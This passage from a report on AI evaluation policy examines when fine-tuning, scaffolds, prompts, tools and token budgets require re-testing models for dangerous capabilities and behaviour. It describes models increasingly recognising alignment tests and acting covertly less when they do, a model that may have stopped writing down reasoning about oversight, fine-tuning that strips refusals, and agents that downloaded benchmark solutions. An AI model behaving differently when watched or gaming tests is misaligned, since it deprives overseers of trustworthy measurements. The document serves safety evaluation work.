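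The content of the answers is still the most useful thing to look at, but it isn't a complete guide. In the controlled comparison, bad advice did far more harm than good advice on the same questions. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones caused some too. A harmless-looking dataset can also resemble the model's safety-training data, a similarity that *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists among the factors earlier researchers have linked to a loss of safety.

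How far a model moves also depends on how thoroughly it learns the data. Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment mostly grew as the training loss fell, meaning as the model's answers came closer to the bad ones it was learning from. None of the several training schedules they tried taught the model the material equally well with much less misalignment. The pattern is looser with harmless data. Qi and colleagues saw more damage from larger adjustments per step and from smaller batches of examples, but extra passes through the data didn't necessarily add to the damage.

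The shift also depends on the model, though larger models don't seem to shift less. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in Domingues and colleagues' study, had the second-highest shift. The two newest models shifted least, which might be encouraging, but Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may be due to how it was fine-tuned. It has an unusual design, and LoRA left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched. A different training method might move it much further.

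Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict how well a model would answer a test question after fine-tuning. They used the model's internal activity while it read the question before fine-tuning, which explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well it answered afterwards. Such predictions could help a developer choose which questions to include in a re-check, but they leave at least half of the variation unexplained, so they can't justify skipping the re-check.

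For the garden-centre chain, these findings suggest a fairly low but non-zero risk if the letters are polite and accurate and the training is gentle. The chain would want to test refusals across many categories and ask many harmless questions unrelated to gardening, because earlier narrow tests left those out.

### Training can make a model better at recognising tests

Every comparison so far assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it does elsewhere. Further training can weaken that assumption. In a joint study in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, compared an early and a late version of a model from one long reinforcement learning run. On tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the early version wrote in its reasoning that this looked like such a test in 2% of cases, and the late version did so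 in 20.6%.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds that the run was part of training the o3 model, took place before any safety training and contained no alignment tests. Nobody had taught the model to spot such tests, but as it learned to solve hard problems for a score, it reasoned more and more about who was scoring it and how. In one test, OpenAI told the model that a high score would block its release, and the model's mentions of being evaluated became more common as training went on. There was no such increase when OpenAI told it that a low score would block release.

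Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how the joint study checked whether it does. The model acted covertly more often when researchers removed test-aware passages from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The effect was clear but partial, and Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, says that nobody fully knows why.

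A small calculation shows what this does to a before-and-after comparison. Let s be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and b its rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested and never when it does (both rates are invented). If it recognises 2% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If further training raises recognition to 20.6% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, and the model appears to have improved. If the same training also raises the 10% rate to 12%, the measured rate is 9.5%, so a re-check would show a slight improvement even though the model had become worse.

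One of OpenAI's own results is hard to interpret for this reason. It comes from a test of whether a model will falsify records under pressure. Between the end of that run and the release of o3, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, while reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model became more honest or stopped writing such thoughts down.

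The distortion can also go the other way, since a model may behave badly in a simulation because it can tell that its actions have no consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. In several of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about oversight increased but the rate of bad behaviour stayed about as high as before. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The calculation above therefore shows what could happen, and a developer has to find out whether it happens with its own model.

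Counting how often a model mentions being tested corrects only roughly for test awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversation using the models' internal activity. At least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no sign of test awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. They also followed the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model through its training. The share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness was 0.9% in the base model, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. They note that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

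Capability comparisons are affected less. In OpenAI's run, the model never explicitly identified a capability test as an alignment test, though its general reasoning about how answers would be graded increased on capability tests too. When comparing propensities, a developer should at least measure how often each version recognises alignment tests. If that rate has changed, an unchanged misbehaviour score is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has stayed the same.

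### Testing a worst case in advance

For capabilities, a developer can cover many later fine-tunes with one demanding test. The developer fine-tunes the model to make it as dangerous as possible, then evaluates the result. This gives a direct estimate of U + D in the earlier inequality, the highest score a fine-tuned version could plausibly reach. If that estimate is safely below the threshold T, an ordinary fine-tune by a less determined customer should score below T too.

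Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Because OpenAI could not withdraw the weights or control their use after release, testing only the released version would not have been enough. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods. One round of training removed its refusals almost completely with little loss of general ability. Further training focused on biology, with access to a web browser, and on computer security.

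Some of the apparent gain in biology came from removing refusals. On one written test, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above human experts. The fine-tuned version remained well below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues compared this worst-case version with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On a set of outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two scored about the same. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

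Testing a worst-case version gives a much stronger basis for judging later changes than testing the released model alone. Because the worst-case version no longer refused requests, the conclusion doesn't depend on safeguards still working after someone fine-tunes the model. If the garden-centre chain trained gpt-oss on its letters, it would have little reason to repeat the biology tests.

As with any elicitation, another team might draw out more capability, so a developer should add an allowance to the estimate and repeat the exercise from time to time. Wallace and colleagues also left out AI self-improvement, reasoning that the model was far from the threshold and a modest fine-tune was unlikely to close the gap. That is reasonable when the margin is wide, but the method helps much less with a model already near or over a threshold. OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology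 by then, and fine-tuning such a model to be more capable could only have confirmed that its release depended on safeguards.

A capability ceiling also doesn't limit how a model tends to behave. Even if the fine-tuned assistant is no better at biology than the tested worst case, it might lie to customers or flatter them, as GPT-4o flattered users after an update in 2025. The chain would still have to re-check the assistant's behaviour, and its refusals if the product relies on them.

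Distillation needs more caution than an ordinary fine-tune. It trains a second model, usually smaller, on the first model's answers. The second model can learn the first's skills without its refusals, unless the training answers include refusals. Domingues and colleagues also cite work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which models passed on behavioural traits through data that had no visible connection to them, so reading the data isn't enough to rule this out. A worst-case test of the first model doesn't show what somebody could do with the second, which has different weights and may respond differently to training.

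Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, is a milder change than fine-tuning. It adds no training data, so it is unlikely to give a model dangerous skills that the worst-case test missed. But it slightly alters nearly every weight, so a developer should check that the compressed version customers will use still refuses harmful requests.

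## How far prompts, scaffolds, tools and thinking time can move a model

A developer can change every part of a configuration except the weights without training anything. Such a change sometimes moves a test score by tens of points, but in some experiments, swapping one scaffold for another made no more difference than running the same test twice.

### One model with two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model received two official scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they need few moves compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit that makes the benchmark, ran Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the "Standard"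 harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter".

The harnesses differ in how much information they carry forward as the model works. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long.

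OpenAI had found in July that these two features matter a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra show the same kind of effect.

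Astra's two headline scores come from different thinking budgets: 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Thinking effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
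| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The effect of the thinking budget depended on the scaffold. Cutting the budget from maximum to low lowered Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by less than one point in the Provider Adapter. This may be partly because scores near 100% have little room to differ. Still, a developer who measured the effect in one scaffold would have badly misjudged it in the other.

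ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter score to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Many reports mixed them up. The technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, describes how Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%, a comparison TNW had also made. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's.

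The higher score is the relevant one for a claim about the most a model can do. An evaluator who had taken 62.7% as Astra's upper bound would have been too low by 37 points, and anyone with access to OpenAI's interface could have shown this by turning on two settings. An agent that forgets what it learned at the start of a puzzle game would probably also do badly at dangerous tasks that take many steps, such as breaking into a computer network.

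### When a new scaffold makes little difference

Programming tests usually show much smaller effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three widely used programming scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent). They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On 45 hard tasks, repeating a run typically changed 13% of outcomes, from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%.

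On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared the three scaffolds in pairs on four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. OpenCode stops when a single response reaches the length limit, which ended 34 attempts, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code reached its limit in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. But OpenCode wasn't worse in general. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, and the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

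In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared each company's own scaffold with a neutral one on private tasks that the models could not have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. Opus's average may hide two opposite effects. It scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one on 61 tasks from real software projects, but 23.7 points higher on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. If the pattern holds, a re-check that reported only the average would miss both effects.

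Other sources report larger differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on a programming benchmark when it moved to a scaffold from xAI, its developer, and a spread of 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Liu and Han give two reasons for caution about such numbers. Most come from a single run, and in one study ten repeats with nothing changed differed by up to 6 points. Some scaffolds were also badly connected to the test. One scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one, so the gap is a poor measure of how the scaffold performs in normal use.

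Some scaffold changes do have large effects, which tend to appear when the old scaffold was holding the model back. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gave a model a very small working memory and compared two ways of managing it. The first kept the whole conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the memory filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or got stuck. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks with the second method and 43 with the first, and three other models also improved. When the model had plenty of memory, the two methods gave similar results on two of three benchmarks.

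Lost reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, the small memory in Lewis's experiment and OpenCode's cut-off responses all kept a model from using abilities it already had. If the original evaluators gave the model ample memory, generous limits and good tools, another competent scaffold will probably add little on average. This is somewhat reassuring because popular programming scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. They also cite a finding that 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain in score but nearly doubled the amount of text the model processed. However, the average is a poor guide to how a particular model will do on a particular task. In Gringras's safety tests, one scaffold moved two models' results in opposite directions.

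Tools follow a similar pattern. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the command line. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal result both times, presumably because it could do much the same work with the remaining tools. Internet access had a much larger effect. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution from GitHub in 71% of attempts, and Liu and Han had to discard those runs. The models had found the answers without becoming any better at programming. A developer should ask what a new tool lets the model reach that it couldn't reach before. A second search box for plant names would add little to what the garden-centre assistant can do, but the power to issue refunds would add a great deal.

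### Thinking time and token budgets

Giving a model more time to work can raise its score without any change to the scaffold. Developers measure the amount of work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

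Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each tenfold increase added about the same amount. If S is the number of steps completed and N the number of tokens, the relationship is

S = a + b × log₁₀(N),

where a and b depend on the model. Suppose a model completes 12 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. The formula then predicts 20 steps with a billion. The line has to flatten eventually, because the attack has only 32 steps, but AISI saw no sign of flattening within the budgets it tested.

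A larger budget also takes no particular skill to use, as AISI notes, whereas a good scaffold takes an engineer some time to build. Increasing the budget is therefore one of the easiest ways for an attacker to get more out of a model than its evaluators did. In AISI's collection of smaller hacking tasks, about 8% were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. Evaluators who stopped earlier would have missed those abilities. The effect is strongest in cybersecurity and software but also appears in other kinds of work. Across seven benchmarks, AISI found that more computing power raised success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

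AISI found in tests alongside the security company Irregular that newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones. A re-check with a small budget could therefore miss an improvement. An updated model might match the reference model at 10 million tokens but outperform it at 100 million, if training has made it better at using long runs. Even 100 million may be too few for some models. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with that budget, AISI expected its results to keep improving with more tokens.

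An upper bound on a model's ability should therefore state a budget, such as "at most 42% with 100 million tokens". If a product raises its limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million, the earlier evaluation covers the change only if it tested the model with at least 100 million. Lowering the budget is much less worrying. It can occasionally raise a score, as when Astra did better in the Standard harness with no thinking than with a little, but it is unlikely to raise a model's ability above what an evaluation with a generous budget found. These experiments measured only ability, so a developer that halves the thinking budget still has to check whether the model behaves differently.

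Using more tokens doesn't help if the scaffold wastes them. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. Much of the extra cost came from sending long instructions and old reasoning to the model again at every step. The effect of turning off thinking also depended on the scaffold. It lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised it in the other two scaffolds, by amounts that could easily be chance.

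### Retrying and writing new tools

Some agents revise their own work many times, and some also write new tools as they go. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that a developer should treat these two kinds of agent differently, even when the weights stay the same.

Their argument starts with an agent that repeatedly improves a piece of code. Score the quality of the code from 0 to 1, and let B be the best quality the agent can reach with its current tools. If the first draft has quality V₀ and each round t adds a gain ηₜ, all the gains together can't exceed the room that was left at the start:

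η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

Suppose the first draft scores 0.4 and the highest score the agent can reach, B, is 0.7. The agent can gain at most 0.3 in total, however many rounds it runs, so the gain per round must shrink towards zero. Retrying alone does not change B.

An agent may be able to raise B by writing its own tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that can't check its corrections because one test passes and fails at random. The agent writes a small script that isolates the faulty test, and in every later round it can use the script to check corrections it previously couldn't judge. If this raises B to 0.85, an agent whose progress had almost stopped near 0.7 can start improving again without any change to its weights.

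In this argument, the weights still set a final limit, which is the best quality the model could reach with any scaffold it could build. But that limit may be far above anything the evaluators measured. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say openly that they assume both that new tools raise B and that the weights impose a final limit, and they did not test either assumption.

The inequality shows that gains from retrying must eventually run out, but not how soon. AISI's hacking agents were still improving at 100 million tokens. A developer who gives an agent many more attempts than the original evaluation allowed should therefore re-check it.

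Running several copies of an agent and picking the best answer has the same kind of limit, because the result can't be better than the best copy could reach. Letting the copies vote could do better, but only if they fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one model family, and on 23 of 55 tasks, most of them failed.

Their main experiment compared a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, with a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, on those 55 programming tasks. Each agent had four rounds, and between rounds it received either no information about its previous attempt, the attempt itself, or the attempt and a list of the tests it still failed. Sonnet solved 85 to 89% of the tasks and Haiku 44 to 49%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The choice of model explained about half of the variation in the results, and the type of feedback had no detectable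 effect. Average gains per round shrank from 0.156 to 0.029 for Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.033 for Haiku, perhaps partly because the agents stopped once they had solved a task, which left only the harder tasks for later rounds.

The model therefore mattered more than feedback, the only other factor in the experiment. But the result can't show that models matter more than scaffolds, because all the agents had the same tools and the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting a feedback effect as small as the one it measured. To find that out, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, which they haven't yet run, that would keep one model fixed and add abilities one at a time: running tests, then searching code, then writing tools and keeping them for later rounds.

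Current models write tools for themselves. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run its own programs. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened on screen. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is hard to compare with the results of people who had neither a computer nor a notepad.

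Many evaluations already cover some of this. AISI's testing software, Inspect, includes an agent that can write and run programs during a task, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out. But evaluators commonly start each task with a clean computer, as Liu and Han did, so the agent can't build up a collection of tools from one task to the next, which a product may allow. If the garden-centre assistant could save the scripts it writes for the order database, it might have fifty untested scripts after a month. Most company policies would not require a new evaluation, because they tie evaluations largely to training and the developer would have released nothing new.

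### Improvements that others find after release

Outsiders can also make a model more capable without its developer changing anything, by finding a better way to use it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring all such improvements by how much more computing power the developer would have needed for training to get the same result.

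Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power C scores 50% on a test, and a new search tool raises its score to 60%. If a model without the tool would need 5C of training to score 60%, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. In general,

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C,

where C′ is the training compute that an unaided model would need to match the improved one.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published results instead of running experiments, so they could often calculate only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20. The table shows some of their other estimates.

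| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT, which used a web browser | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
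| LATS, an agent scaffold | More than 10 on programming | 0 | About 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Those figures came from models far weaker than today's, and developers have since built many of the techniques into training, so asking a current model to think step by step would not add another ninefold gain. The gains were also often narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and not much else. But the problem persists because many of these improvements cost less than 1% as much as training a leading model, so many more people could afford to look for them.

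In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI divide "non-model gains" into three kinds by source. Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, and systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, prompts and narrow fine-tuning. Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. Their examples include Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability, and a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for hacking in 2025.

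Goemans and colleagues accept that most products built on a model don't extend what the best systems can do. They also discuss the objection that the model is still the main constraint, since most of the impressive scaffolds depend on a leading model. Liu and Han's results support that objection, at least for programming, because changing the model affected twice as many tasks as changing the scaffold. However, severe risk depends on the best scaffold a capable attacker can find, and tests of three popular products are weak evidence of what that scaffold could do. Goemans and colleagues add that better methods let weaker, more widely available models do what only leading models could do before, so more people gain access to a dangerous ability even if the best systems don't improve.

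If nobody can find the most a model can do, evaluators need a more modest target. Goemans and colleagues suggest estimating what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when a test can establish this. The red team stands in for the attackers, so its result is a credible upper bound only if the team is at least as capable as the attackers. A hundred full-time specialists could plausibly do at least as well as any terrorist acting alone, but they could not match everyone in the world who works on machine learning. Over a few years, some of those people will probably find methods that the team missed.

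Redwood's solution is to treat the outside world as fixed for a short period, evaluate the model under current conditions, and repeat the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve. Testers can read the same published research as attackers, so each new round can include the latest methods. Goemans and colleagues likewise recommend that developers watch public leaderboards, research papers and code-sharing sites for new techniques and re-assess models already in use.

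New methods affect re-checks too. In the earlier example, the upper bounds were 42% for the reference model and 8 points for the gain from fine-tuning, and the threshold was 60%. Suppose someone publishes a scaffold that raises the reference model's upper bound to 56%. A re-check with the old scaffold would still put the new model at no more than 50%. If fine-tuning adds as much in the new scaffold as in the old one, the correct figure is 64%, which is above the threshold. When a better scaffold appears, the developer therefore has to rerun the reference model in it.

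Repeated evaluation helps only if the developer can act on the result. As Redwood Research notes, this requires the model to remain secure on the developer's own servers, where the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. If a later test of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss reveals a new danger, the developer can only warn people, so it has to leave a larger allowance for future methods of improving the model's performance. Davidson and colleagues called this allowance a "safety buffer", meaning that the developer puts protections in place at a lower level of ability than the one it considers hazardous.

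### System prompts

Changes to the system prompt usually create a different kind of risk from other changes to a model's setup. A new instruction can make an assistant ruder, more flattering or more willing to answer, but it seldom gives the model a skill it didn't have.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that putting a few solved examples in the prompt improved performance on one language benchmark as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute. Current models depend much less on such help. In Liu and Han's experiments, the system prompt and tool descriptions came to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Across four models and the larger set of tasks, the average difference in score between the two was 0.2 points. The extra text didn't make the models much better at programming, though the tools also differed, so this wasn't a clean test of prompts.

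If the original evaluators searched hard for prompts that bring out the most a model can do, a product team writing instructions for a shopping assistant is unlikely to get more out of it by accident. But no comparable search covers everything a model might be inclined to do. If the team tells the assistant to be "direct and never preachy", it might drop only some unwanted lectures, or it might also stop warning customers that a pesticide is poisonous to cats. Someone has to test the assistant with those instructions to find out.

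The company can write and publish such a line in minutes, without a training run and possibly without changing the version number that customers see. At more than two releases a day, many of them with new prompts, a scaffold's developers can't have given each change anything like a full evaluation. Even careful testing can miss a problem, as Anthropic's did with the line that limited Claude Code's replies. The consequences can be much worse than clumsy programming, as the behaviour of xAI's chatbot Grok showed after a prompt change in July 2025.

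Customers write system prompts too, and the model's developer can't review them all. The developer can test the model with a range of prompts before release, including some that encourage bad behaviour, and tell customers which instructions proved risky. Each customer then has to re-check its own prompt. The garden-centre chain would ask the same few hundred questions before and after each change, including plenty of requests the assistant should refuse and some ordinary ones where it should give a warning. The chain should also look for any line in the prompt that acts as a safeguard. If one sentence is the only thing stopping the assistant from issuing large refunds, deleting it matters much more than changing the assistant's tone.

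## When developers' own policies call for a full evaluation

Most leading AI developers have published a policy on severe risks. Many of these policies contain triggers, which are conditions set in advance that call for a re-check or a full evaluation. When METR compared twelve policies in December 2025, nine had rules on when or how often to evaluate a model, and the other three, from Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI, had none. Magic and Naver had such rules but no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities, so they could have kept to their schedules with tests too weak to reveal much of what a model could do.

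The policies use five kinds of trigger, often in combination.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | New models and long training runs, before anyone has tested the result | Cheap fine-tunes, and changes to prompts, scaffolds, tools or safeguards |
| Calendar time | Small changes that add up, including new methods found by outsiders | A dangerous change made just after the last evaluation, until the next one |
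| A measured rise in capability | Any change that makes the model better at the tested tasks, whatever the cause | Weaker safeguards, worse behaviour, and skills that the tests leave out |
| A change in deployment | Wider access, new tools or published weights, even if the model stays the same | Retraining behind an unchanged product |
| An officer's discretion | Unusual cases that no rule foresaw | Changes that nobody reports to the officer, or that the company is reluctant to delay |

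Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. It started with fixed numbers and has since replaced most of them with judgement.

### Effective compute and the calendar

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, so it grows when a developer uses more computing power or uses it more efficiently:

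growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in efficiency.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold increase overall. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months (log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 years).

Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so the developer can schedule the evaluation in advance. The trigger also doesn't depend on a test that a model might fail because of a poor prompt. But the amount of training is a poor guide to most changes after release. Training on the garden-centre chain's ten thousand letters would add a tiny fraction of 1% to a leading model's training compute. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A new scaffold adds no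 training, but Davidson and colleagues found that many such improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Anthropic's three-month rule covered improvements of this kind.

The fourfold interval made sense because the 2023 policy also asked for a sixfold buffer, a margin expressed in compute instead of points. Evaluators should show that a model would stay below the threshold even with six times the effective compute. If they showed this for a model with effective compute E, the next test was due by 4E and the model would not reach the threshold before 6E, so it would still be short of the threshold by a factor of at least 1.5 when it was next tested.

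The buffer proved difficult to establish. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to show the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Version 2 of the policy, in October 2024, replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results. It kept the fourfold interval, which had lost part of its justification, because testing at every fourfold increase is frequent enough only if the developer has good reason to think that the threshold is more than a fourfold increase away.

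Anthropic concluded that the calendar rule's three-month deadline encouraged rushed work, and extended it to six months. In 2024, it had finished a round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Even so, some evaluations lacked basic methods such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.

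Under version 2, a model first went through a preliminary assessment, which served as a re-check. A full assessment was due if effective compute had grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, could also ask for one. With ninefold growth a year, six months would pass before effective compute had grown fourfold, so the compute trigger would come first only if progress were much faster. At 81-fold growth a year, which is what Anthropic means by a doubled rate of progress in the same example, a fourfold increase takes less than four months.

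### Anthropic's "significantly more capable" test

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the compute trigger. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, and some models that only Anthropic's staff use. For each model, Anthropic must describe its evaluations of capability and alignment, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, so it can sometimes use results from a closely related model to assess a fine-tuned version.

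Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed.

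These rules call for published analyses, and Anthropic decides how much new testing each one needs. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, which could mean a full evaluation or something much smaller. The policy also doesn't define "significantly" by a number of points or any other measure. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret it.

The calendar rule leaves fairly long gaps. After a change made the day after the chosen date, up to 30 days could pass before the current report appears and another six months before the next one. At two releases a day, a programming scaffold would go through about 400 versions in that time.

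The comparison with earlier models can also miss a series of small improvements. A public analysis can appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model, and the next model then has to be significantly better than that one to trigger a separate analysis. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the last fully evaluated model had an upper bound of 42%. Anthropic then releases four models, each 5 points better than the one before, with system cards that discuss these risks. If 5 points don't count as significant, none of the four triggers a separate analysis, but the last one has an upper bound of 62%. This matters less if the system cards describe thorough testing, and the next Risk Report has to cover whichever models are still available. But the rule would be safer if it compared each release with the last fully evaluated model.

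Anthropic's policy has a separate rule for changes to safeguards. Anthropic must either keep its safeguards as the last Risk Report describes them or track noteworthy changes and report them, usually in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. That requires some testing, but the policy doesn't specify any. A classifier that stops working properly after an update could therefore go without a new evaluation for months, unless Anthropic's monitoring finds the fault.

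### OpenAI's list of covered deployments

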